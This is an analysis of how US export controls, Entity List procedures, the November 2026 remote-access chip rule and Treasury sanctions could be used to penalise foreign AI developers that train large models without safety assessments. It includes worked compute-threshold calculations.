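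The agencies may also disagree about what the listing is for. The Commerce Department might promise to remove a Chinese laboratory from the list once auditors approve its training procedures. After the auditors approve, Commerce, State and Energy might vote for removal while the Defense Department votes against it because it suspects the laboratory of working for the Chinese military, a concern that had nothing to do with the original listing. BIS "may" remove a party that has reformed, but it doesn't have to. A laboratory that expects to stay listed even after it reforms will be reluctant to pay for the audits or let foreigners into its data centres.

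One agency's objection to removal can be overruled. Commerce could take the case to more senior bodies, which don't have to decide unanimously, and ultimately to the President. A promise of removal is therefore much more reliable from the President than from a Commerce official. Removal would still depend on the President's willingness to overrule a department on a national security question, and a later committee could put the developer back on the list by majority vote.

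The committee could reduce the problem by writing the reward into the original entry. The entry could state, for instance, that officials will approve chip sales to the developer as long as an independent auditor certifies its training runs. An agency that later regretted the offer couldn't withdraw it through the committee, because changing an entry requires a unanimous vote. However, officials would still decide whether each application met the condition, and BIS could rewrite the underlying regulation.

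### Going to court

A developer that the committee turns down can't use the Commerce Department's internal appeals procedure. Companies usually challenge federal decisions in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Congress barred these challenges for most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act. A listed company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but these claims are much harder to win.

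The Commerce Department listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Act did not authorise listings over human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the listing, because the company had not shown that the department had clearly overstepped its authority. A developer arguing that the Act doesn't mention AI safety would have to meet the same test, which is the main reason to think a safety listing could survive in court even if it fitted the standard badly.

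Chinese companies have had more success challenging the Pentagon's lists of alleged Chinese military companies. Xiaomi won an injunction against an earlier version in 2021, and the Pentagon then removed the company from the list. The current version, the 1260H list, is separate from the Entity List. It restricts Pentagon contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of their products through third parties.

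The Pentagon added Alibaba to the 1260H list on 8 June 2026. A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed one. Lobbying firms therefore had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors, and they dropped Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban* reports that more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew.

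On 26 October a federal judge in California, Eumi K. Lee, ordered the government to stop enforcing the lobbying restriction in Alibaba's case. She found that Alibaba would probably succeed in showing that the restriction violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. She left Alibaba on the list because she wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the designation, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*. Two BYD subsidiaries sued over the same restriction in September.

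Alibaba's win would therefore be of little direct use to a developer on the Entity List, because that list has no such lobbying rule. A laboratory with no office, property or lobbyists in the United States would also have a weaker claim to constitutional protection. Alibaba has promised to "seek all legal avenues" over the Apex listing as well, but there it will face the much narrower review that Changji Esquel did. The right to lobby may help Alibaba more than a lawsuit, because a listed company has to persuade every agency on the committee.

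### How far a listing reaches into a company group

A large technology company may train models in one subsidiary, rent computing through another and own shares in dozens more. Under the standard the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally used, a listing covers only the named company and any branch that isn't "legally distinct" from it, even if the branch trades under another name. A separately incorporated subsidiary can buy American goods unless BIS lists it too. Because companies could get around a listing by creating new subsidiaries, BIS had to keep publishing new rules to name them.

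The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 in line with the trade truce with China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), so the older standard applies for now.

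In an example adapted from BIS, a listed developer owns 35% of a Malaysian cloud company and a listed chipmaker owns another 15%. Together they hold 50%, so the Affiliates Rule covers the cloud company. If the developer's entry has a presumption of denial and the chipmaker's has case-by-case review, the stricter policy applies. If the cloud company owns half of a data-centre operator in Thailand, the rule covers that operator too, even though the two listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25%. Under the older standard, American suppliers could sell to the cloud company and the operator without regard to the owners' listings.

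A supplier that can't work out who owns its customer must resolve the doubt, find an applicable licence exception or apply for a licence. It can be liable for an illegal sale even if it acted in good faith.

The rule would still not automatically cover the cloud company if the listed parties owned 49% of it and controlled its board. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the test is ownership, not control. BIS regards such ties as a warning sign that calls for more checks, and it could list the cloud company by name. The rule also extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own, so the Apex listing doesn't restrict sales to Alibaba itself. An unlisted founder could move a training project from a listed laboratory to another company he owns personally, so a safety listing would need to name whoever controls the project.

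Automatic coverage could also apply to subsidiaries that have nothing to do with AI training. They could ask the committee to exclude them, but that would mean modifying the parent's entry, which again takes a unanimous vote.

### A bill on copied models as a template

Congress could settle some of these questions in advance by writing a new ground for listing. The closest example is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026 to punish the unauthorised distillation of American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

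The bill doesn't appear to have gone much further. Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill in June, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

As introduced, the bill would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks". An attack means querying a closed American model without authorisation in order to build or improve another model with its abilities. The querying would also have to evade access controls, involve false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of use that forbid it. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matched the development of another model.

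The End-User Review Committee would then have to vote within 210 days of enactment on whether to add offenders to the Entity List. The President could also block offenders' property under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Possible targets include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

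Oddly, the bill requires a vote only on offenders that officials identify after finishing the first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, they would have 30 days to find another offender and vote on it. The committee could still use the ordinary procedure to list companies identified earlier. Huizenga's June version has the same gap.

Safety is one argument for the bill, but the offence does not depend on it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the bill amended, worries among other things that a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards. The bill's definition of an attacker would include a company that copied a model and then added excellent safeguards, but not one that built a dangerous model from its own data.

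Critics also object that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which private companies write and can change at any time. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that they want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would also punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, and thinks existing law is enough to do so. It would be harder to argue that existing law is enough for safety, since a developer can train a dangerous model without defrauding anyone.

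A law on unregulated training could borrow the bill's structure, though Congress would have to replace most of the contents.

| What the law must define | H.R. 8283 as introduced | A possible safety ground |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Unauthorised extraction from a closed American model | Starting a training run above a stated threshold without an accepted safety assessment |
| Who is responsible | The attacker, sellers of fraudulent accounts, and affiliates at least 50% owned | The developer, whoever controls it, and perhaps a data centre that knowingly hosted the run |
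| Evidence | Query patterns, linked accounts and timing | Evidence of the run's size and of any refusal to allow tests |
| Exemption | Training that the model's owner permits | Training under equivalent rules |
| Removal | No special procedure for the Entity List | Stated conditions, a deadline and a vote |

Congress would have to decide whether to punish developers for training runs that finished before the law took effect. A developer listed for such a run would have had no way to avoid the listing, and it can't take back a model whose weights it has already published. A law aimed at changing behaviour should probably cover only later runs and give developers time to arrange an assessment. The case for covering earlier runs is stronger if the aim is to slow a developer that already has a dangerous model.

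The removal terms would need the most care. Congress could require BIS to remove a developer once independent auditors had confirmed its compliance for a year, unless a majority of the committee voted to keep it on the list for a stated safety reason. An agency with evidence of military work would have to propose a separate listing on that ground and win a majority vote. A developer with large military contracts might then be removed on safety grounds but listed again for its military work, so the offer of removal would mainly attract laboratories that the US government has no other reason to list.

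## What a listing cuts off: chips, rented computing, software and models

An Entity List designation would take less from a Chinese AI developer than from one in most other countries, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to every company based in China. A French developer, for example, can buy the best American chips today but would need a licence if BIS listed it. Neither developer would automatically lose rented computing or online access to American models.

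| Input | What a listing adds for a Chinese developer | What it adds for a French developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | It already needs a licence and would probably lose any chance of getting one | It would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Ordinary servers and parts | A licence requirement for many goods it can now buy freely | The same |
| Chip-design software | A licence requirement for products not yet restricted | A licence requirement for nearly all American products |
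| Rented computing | Little, because large rentals abroad already need a licence | No automatic restriction |
| American models used online | No automatic restriction | No automatic restriction |
| Published open weights | Nothing | Nothing |

### Advanced chips

BIS has required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to companies based in China, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they take delivery, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. Until this year, BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial.

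In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review some chip sales to China and Macau case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best. The seller has to certify, among other things, that American customers won't wait longer for their own orders, and that it will send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer trains its models or tests them for safety.

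A listed laboratory would probably be unable to buy H200s under this policy or rent time on those that another Chinese company had bought. The seller must certify that no end-user control prohibits the sale, and the Entity List is such a control. The buyer must also screen out remote users who are "prohibited part 744 parties", a category that includes listed companies.

At the moment this would have very little effect on a Chinese developer, which would lose only the chance to buy the chips if the trade reopens. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then restricted imports, and by November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On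 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

A French developer's position depends on the foreign direct product rule. Suppose TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan and a distributor ships it straight to Marseille, so that the chip never enters the United States. To find out whether American rules apply, the distributor has to answer three questions:

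1. Did American technology, software or equipment go into making the chip? TSMC's factories use American machines, so the answer is yes.
2. Is it the kind of advanced chip, or a computer containing one, that the rule covers? An H200 is.
3. Does the rule extend to the destination? The advanced-computing version applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

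The chip is therefore subject to American export rules, but BIS doesn't require a licence for an ordinary sale to a French company, so the distributor can deliver it. If BIS lists the French developer, the same delivery needs a licence. It would still need one if a Taiwanese company built the chip into a server first, because the chip stays subject to the rules inside a foreign-made product, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

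Exporting the same H200 to a Chinese buyer requires a licence whether or not the buyer is on the list. The January policy of case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a direct shipment from Taiwan. An H200 bound for China under that policy therefore has to go to the United States first, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and the laboratory tests the chip.

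A plain listing does less to stop cheaper foreign-made chips. If a Taiwanese company designs a basic networking chip and TSMC makes it, the advanced-computing rule doesn't cover it, and the designer may be free to sell it to a listed developer. BIS can close that gap by adding a "footnote 4" designation to the developer's entry. A separate foreign direct product rule then covers a much wider range of goods made with American technology and meant for that developer. BIS did this in October 2023 to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The footnote might matter more than the listing itself for a Chinese AI developer that already can't get the best chips.

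### Ordinary servers and parts

A training cluster also needs storage, networking equipment, power supplies and many servers without AI chips. Chinese companies can buy much of this equipment from American suppliers without a licence. A typical listing requires a licence for everything subject to the export rules, including cables, so it changes a Chinese developer's legal position most for these goods.

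The practical loss is probably modest. Chinese companies make servers and networking equipment themselves. The *de minimis* exception can also exempt a foreign product if controlled American content makes up a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. A developer would have to redesign some systems and find new suppliers, which takes time and money but rarely stops a training run.

A developer that owns thousands of Nvidia processors will see some of them fail, and a listing would cut off its legal supply of American replacements. Its cluster would shrink slowly, and it could keep training in the meantime.

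### Designing its own chips

Some large technology companies, including Alibaba, design their own AI chips. They mostly use design software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens, which runs much of its design-software business from the United States. Exporters already need a US licence to send software for designing the most advanced kinds of transistor to China. In 2025 BIS briefly extended the requirement to a much wider range of design software, dropping the extension that July. A listing would bring back the wider restriction for the listed company.

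The company might feel the loss of design software soon after the listing, because customers usually license it for a fixed period and need a digital key to keep using it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that BIS clarified its controls on such keys in December 2024. A vendor that sent a listed customer a new key without a licence would take a serious legal risk. The customer could turn to Chinese software or pirated copies, which may be worse or harder to maintain.

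A company that designs chips also needs a factory to make them. A listing adds little to the limits Chinese designers already face, because BIS restricts foreign foundries that make advanced AI chips for them, and it tightened those rules in November. Most laboratories buy all their chips from others, so losing design software would hardly affect them.

### Rented computing before November

For years a developer that couldn't buy American chips could still rent them. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the data centre sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to those decisions. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and some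 centres sold the computing power to Chinese customers.

The same reasoning limits an Entity List designation, because a tenant that logs in from Beijing receives no chips. If a data centre bought a cluster specially for one tenant, BIS could argue that the tenant is the true end user. That argument would be much weaker if the tenant rented a few hundred processors that the data centre already owned.

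In May 2025, BIS warned that it might list foreign companies that trained AI models on behalf of Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the warning applied where the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning is an unusually close precedent for a safety listing because it tied a possible listing to a particular training run, though the ground for listing was the model's possible use rather than how carefully it was trained.

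### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS largely closed the gap for Chinese companies with a new section, 744.24, of its export regulations, in force since 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of how powerful a chip is.

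The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already owns. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips legally for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover a customer's customers. If a Singapore company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese developer, the data centre may still need a licence.

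A data centre that already served such customers on a large scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then isn't enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate new content, so it doesn't apply to training a chatbot.

"Linked data centres" count together towards the limit. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese developer 400 of Nvidia's H100 processors in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, and runs both sites as one system. Each H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. If two unconnected operators each rented out 400, each would provide about 6.3 million, which is below the limit. The developer could try to train a single model across both sites, but the close connection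 this requires might make them linked.

BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rented 600 of them to a Chinese developer, the rental would be under the new limit, at about 9.5 million TPP, but over the 50% threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading as a retroactive ban, since operators had good reason to think the rentals were legal.

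BIS's legal authority is also in doubt. Its officials had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let them control remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued in June that existing law gave BIS no power to require a licence for remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency can impose every part of the new rule without new legislation. A data centre that sued would still have to show that BIS had clearly overstepped its powers, which Changji Esquel failed to do. BIS has a stronger case for regulating what happens to an American chip after export than it would have for regulating computing as a service.

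### How much training the limit allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). At the more precise figure of 15,832, a data centre exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100. The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to exceed the limit.

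Processors spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another. If 758 H100s achieve 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 2% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, which about 32,500 H100s could reach in 90 days.

Scher and colleagues' estimate of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1 is well below the published figures for several American models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, has estimated that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

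| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| FRONTIER Act threshold | 10^26 | 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

So a Chinese developer can't train a model as large as Grok 4 in any useful time on rented computing below the limit, but it could train one the size of R1. If it used 8-bit numbers, as some developers now do for much of their training, the same chips could do about twice as many operations, and training a model the size of R1 would take around two and a half months.

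The limit does much less to prevent post-training. At the same rate, 758 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' 10^23 cap on further training in about four days. A developer could therefore rent computing below the limit and substantially improve an open-weight model without anyone needing a licence under the new rule.

The rule also can't take back chips that Chinese companies already own, and a listing wouldn't disable those chips. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Republic World. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations.

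### What a listing adds to the rental rule

If a Chinese developer wants to rent more computing than the limit, a listing might lead BIS to refuse a licence it would otherwise have granted. Below the limit, some data centres might turn a listed developer away to be safe, even if the law let them serve it.

Section 744.24 depends on where a customer or its parent is based, and France isn't on the list of countries. If BIS listed the French developer for refusing safety tests, suppliers would need a licence to sell it H200s, but a data centre in Norway could apparently rent it 50,000 of them without one. To close this large gap in a safety listing, BIS would need to extend the rental rule to listed companies wherever they are based.

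The rule doesn't cover computing inside the United States, because a chip in an American data centre hasn't been exported. A Chinese or listed developer could therefore rent computing in Virginia without breaking this rule. It might have trouble taking the finished model home, because BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, and sending unpublished weights to a listed company could need a licence. American cloud companies might also refuse such a customer for their own reasons.

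BIS could use the rental licences to promote safety without listing anyone. For example, it could approve a large rental on condition that the developer let outside experts test the model before release, and refuse to renew the licence if the developer broke the agreement. This would reward the developer sooner than removal from the Entity List would. The November rule sets no such condition, and Chinese laboratories need the same licence however careful they are.

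### Access to American models

Chinese developers also want access to American models, to use them and to copy their abilities through distillation. A listing wouldn't automatically cut off that access. BIS has historically held that a company doesn't export software by hosting it on an American server and letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as they can't download it. A listed developer that sends questions to a chatbot gets answers without downloading the model.

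American AI companies therefore mostly decide for themselves who can use their services. OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report recounted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The parent companies are all on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which doesn't prohibit sales to them. OpenAI later suspended users connected with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic restricts access from China and Hong Kong, and told senators in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with its Claude models. Even a legal ban wouldn't easily stop a company willing to use false accounts on that scale.

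The Commerce Department has also tried to control access to models directly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos, two models with advanced hacking abilities, to comply with a Commerce directive. Commerce lifted the restrictions within weeks, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Atlantic Council describes the episode as a brief use of export controls to keep the most capable models from adversaries. The directive is hard to reconcile with BIS's older view that remote use isn't an export, but it showed that the government could stop access quickly by instructing the provider, without adding any customer to the Entity List. The quick reversal suggests that Commerce may be reluctant to impose such restrictions again.

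The department has meanwhile dropped its only control written for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the closed weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), another Wiley alert, explains that BIS would normally have refused a licence, except for exports to the United States' closest allies and partners. The rule also covered certain models trained abroad on American chips, so it could have restricted where a foreign developer sent its own model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026.

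Without that control, American companies can presumably send closed weights to most foreign customers without a licence. A listing would restore the licence requirement for the listed developer, since unpublished weights on an American server are still subject to the export rules. But this would rarely matter, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons not to give their weights to a rival.

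### Why published weights escape

Export rules stop applying to most software and technology once someone publishes it. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, publishing means making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on a website where anyone can download it. A listed developer can therefore download an American open-weight model and continue training it without a BIS license. Even the January 2025 control covered only closed weights.

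The exclusion covers only published material, so the export rules could still apply if an American engineer sent the developer unpublished training code or gave it private technical help. Some companies release weights under terms that restrict who may use or redistribute them, and it is less clear that those weights count as published.

A listing also does not stop a foreign developer from releasing its own model, or Americans from downloading the weights. If the government worries that a dangerous model will spread, listing the developer after release is too late. To prevent the release of open weights, the government would have to restrict publication. American developers would probably challenge that under the First Amendment, and a foreign developer could still publish from a server abroad.

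## Exclusion from the financial system

A developer on the Entity List can keep its bank accounts, collect subscriptions and, in most cases, rent computing power and use American models online. Blocking sanctions would end most of that wherever the developer depends on an American company or a payment in dollars. The Treasury can impose them over how a company trains its models only if a presidential declaration of emergency or a law from Congress covers the conduct.

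### From an emergency to a frozen payment

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* recounts that Congress passed it, along with a 1976 law on national emergencies, after discovering that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. To use IEEPA against unregulated training, the government would go through four steps:

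1. The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
2. He signs an executive order describing the conduct that can lead to sanctions, such as training above a stated threshold without an accepted safety assessment. The order normally leaves the choice of targets to the Treasury.
3. OFAC gathers evidence that a particular developer fits the description and adds it to the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, usually without warning.
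4. Banks and other companies check their customers and payments against the list, freeze any property of the developer that they hold, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

The President must explain the emergency to Congress at once and report again every six months. The emergency lapses unless the President renews it each year.

An existing emergency declaration might not be enough to authorize these sanctions, because the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires a new declaration for any new threat. President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over sensitive technologies in China, including AI, but his concern was military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Government lawyers could try to apply that declaration to a dangerous training run in China, but it clearly wouldn't cover one in France. A new declaration would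 probably survive a legal challenge, since courts rarely second-guess a declared emergency, though it would be awkward for a President who opposes binding rules on the same activity at home.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't let the President impose tariffs. The ruling doesn't affect his powers to impose sanctions or freeze assets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court Clipped Trump's Tariff Powers*, and the justices didn't examine what counts as an emergency.

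Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, this requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive takes action of extraordinary economic or political significance. A blocked developer could argue that policing AI training worldwide is such an action. I would not expect the argument to get far, 

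because presidents have frozen foreigners' property under the Act for decades.

A blocked developer has some advantages over one on the Entity List. It can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, although judges usually defer to OFAC, and the government can show classified evidence to the judge alone. OFAC can also lift the sanctions without a unanimous vote of other departments. The frozen money still belongs to the developer, because IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. The Treasury could therefore offer to release the money once the developer accepted safety tests.

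### One invoice

Suppose OFAC blocks a Chinese developer that sells access to its models over the internet, and a company in São Paulo owes it $20,000.

The customer's bank keeps its dollars in an account at a New York bank, known as its correspondent. It asks the correspondent to pay the developer's bank in Shanghai. The correspondent's software finds the developer's name in the payment message, an employee confirms the match, and the correspondent moves the $20,000 into a blocked account that earns interest. Neither the customer nor the developer can then get the money without a licence from OFAC.

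The customer and its bank could also be liable, because IEEPA makes it unlawful to "cause a violation", which can include sending a forbidden payment through New York. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so a bank could risk a $250,000 penalty over a $20,000 invoice. Someone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

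If the customer paid in yuan through Chinese banks, no American company would handle the money and nobody would have to freeze it. A business that already trades with China could pay this way fairly easily.

A sanctioned developer would find it harder to collect payments from individual subscribers. A student in Paris who pays €10 a month by Visa does not use the dollar system, but Visa is an American company and would have to stop serving the developer. The developer could accept Chinese payment services instead, but few students in Paris use them.

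If the student subscribes through an app store, Apple or Google collects the fee, keeps a commission and owes the developer the rest. After the designation, the store would have to freeze that balance. It would probably remove the app too, even if it were free, because distributing it is a service to a blocked company. The developer could offer its Android app on its own website, but most iPhone users could no longer download the app.

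Blocking would also cover transactions that an Entity List designation doesn't. American cloud companies couldn't rent computing power to the developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't sell it access to their models. A Norwegian data centre could legally rent chips to a French developer on the Entity List, but blocking would prevent it from taking the developer's dollars.

### OFAC's 50% rule

OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked parties together own at least 50% of it, even if the company itself is not named on any list. BIS modelled its suspended Affiliates Rule on this rule.

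If OFAC blocks a developer that owns 60% of a Singapore company running its foreign chatbot, a New York bank must also freeze the Singapore company's payments. If the developer sells its founder enough shares to reduce its stake to 49%, OFAC's 50 percent rule stops applying, unless OFAC has also blocked the founder. OFAC would probably suspect a sham sale and could add the Singapore company to its sanctions list by name.

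The rule doesn't cover many large investors' holdings. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had acquired about 36% of Moonshot, so blocking Alibaba wouldn't have blocked Moonshot unless other blocked shareholders owned at least another 14%.

### Limits on American investment

The mildest financial measure restricts only who may invest in a developer, not its property or sales. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum technology, and required investors to report others. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 such reports in the first 21 months.

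The current rules, unusually, already use training compute. They ban investment in a Chinese developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if it trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also ban investment in some military and surveillance systems regardless of size. For other models trained with more than 10^23 operations, an investor must notify the Treasury. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, DeepSeek-R1 would require notification, while a model the size of GPT-4 would trigger the ban. These rules are the closest American financial restrictions come to penalizing large-scale training, but a developer can't escape them by adopting safety rules.

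In October 2026 the Treasury proposed dropping the threshold. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. They would also cover companies that "enhance or extend" somebody else's model, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). Comments are due on 7 December, and the current rules apply until the Treasury finishes the new ones.

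The proposal would make this instrument worse for safety purposes, because laboratories would lose American investors regardless of their size or how much testing they did. To reward safety, the Treasury would have to keep a threshold and exempt developers working under equivalent rules, and it isn't clear that the underlying statute permits such an exemption. Congress wrote that statute mainly to address military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. It applies only to China and five other countries, so Congress would have to amend it before the Treasury could use it against a French developer.

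The rules have large exceptions. Americans can still buy many publicly traded securities and invest through some funds, according to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The proposal would also exempt banks that underwrite share offerings. But the Treasury does enforce the rules over small sums. Its first penalty was $200,000 for failing to report an AI investment of roughly $92,000, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

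### The ban on buying shares

A separate executive order, issued in November 2020 and revised in 2021, bars Americans from buying publicly traded shares or bonds of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. OFAC added the AI company SenseTime to the list in December 2021, days before a planned share sale.

A company on this list keeps its property and can still sell to Americans. The 50% rule doesn't apply, so OFAC has to name each subsidiary whose securities it wants to cover.

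The order covers companies in China's defence and surveillance technology sectors. A developer that trains a large civilian model without safety rules belongs to neither, so the President would have to amend the order and probably declare a new emergency.

### Blocking an AI company

In October 2026 the US government blocked Shanghai Zhisuan, a start-up that developed software to help train AI models. It also blocked the start-up's alleged backers, the venture capital firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates. A federal jury had found in January that Shanghai Zhisuan's founder, the former Google engineer Ding Linwei, stole Google's trade secrets.

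According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), the US government accused MiraclePlus of providing Zhisuan's seed financing. MiraclePlus denied investing and said nobody had contacted it before the announcement.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties for MiraclePlus's funds. OFAC froze all their property within American reach and banned transactions with them, except imports of goods. It also barred them from foreign exchange and bank transfers under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from making significant investments in them. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

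The legal basis was a January 2023 statute that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

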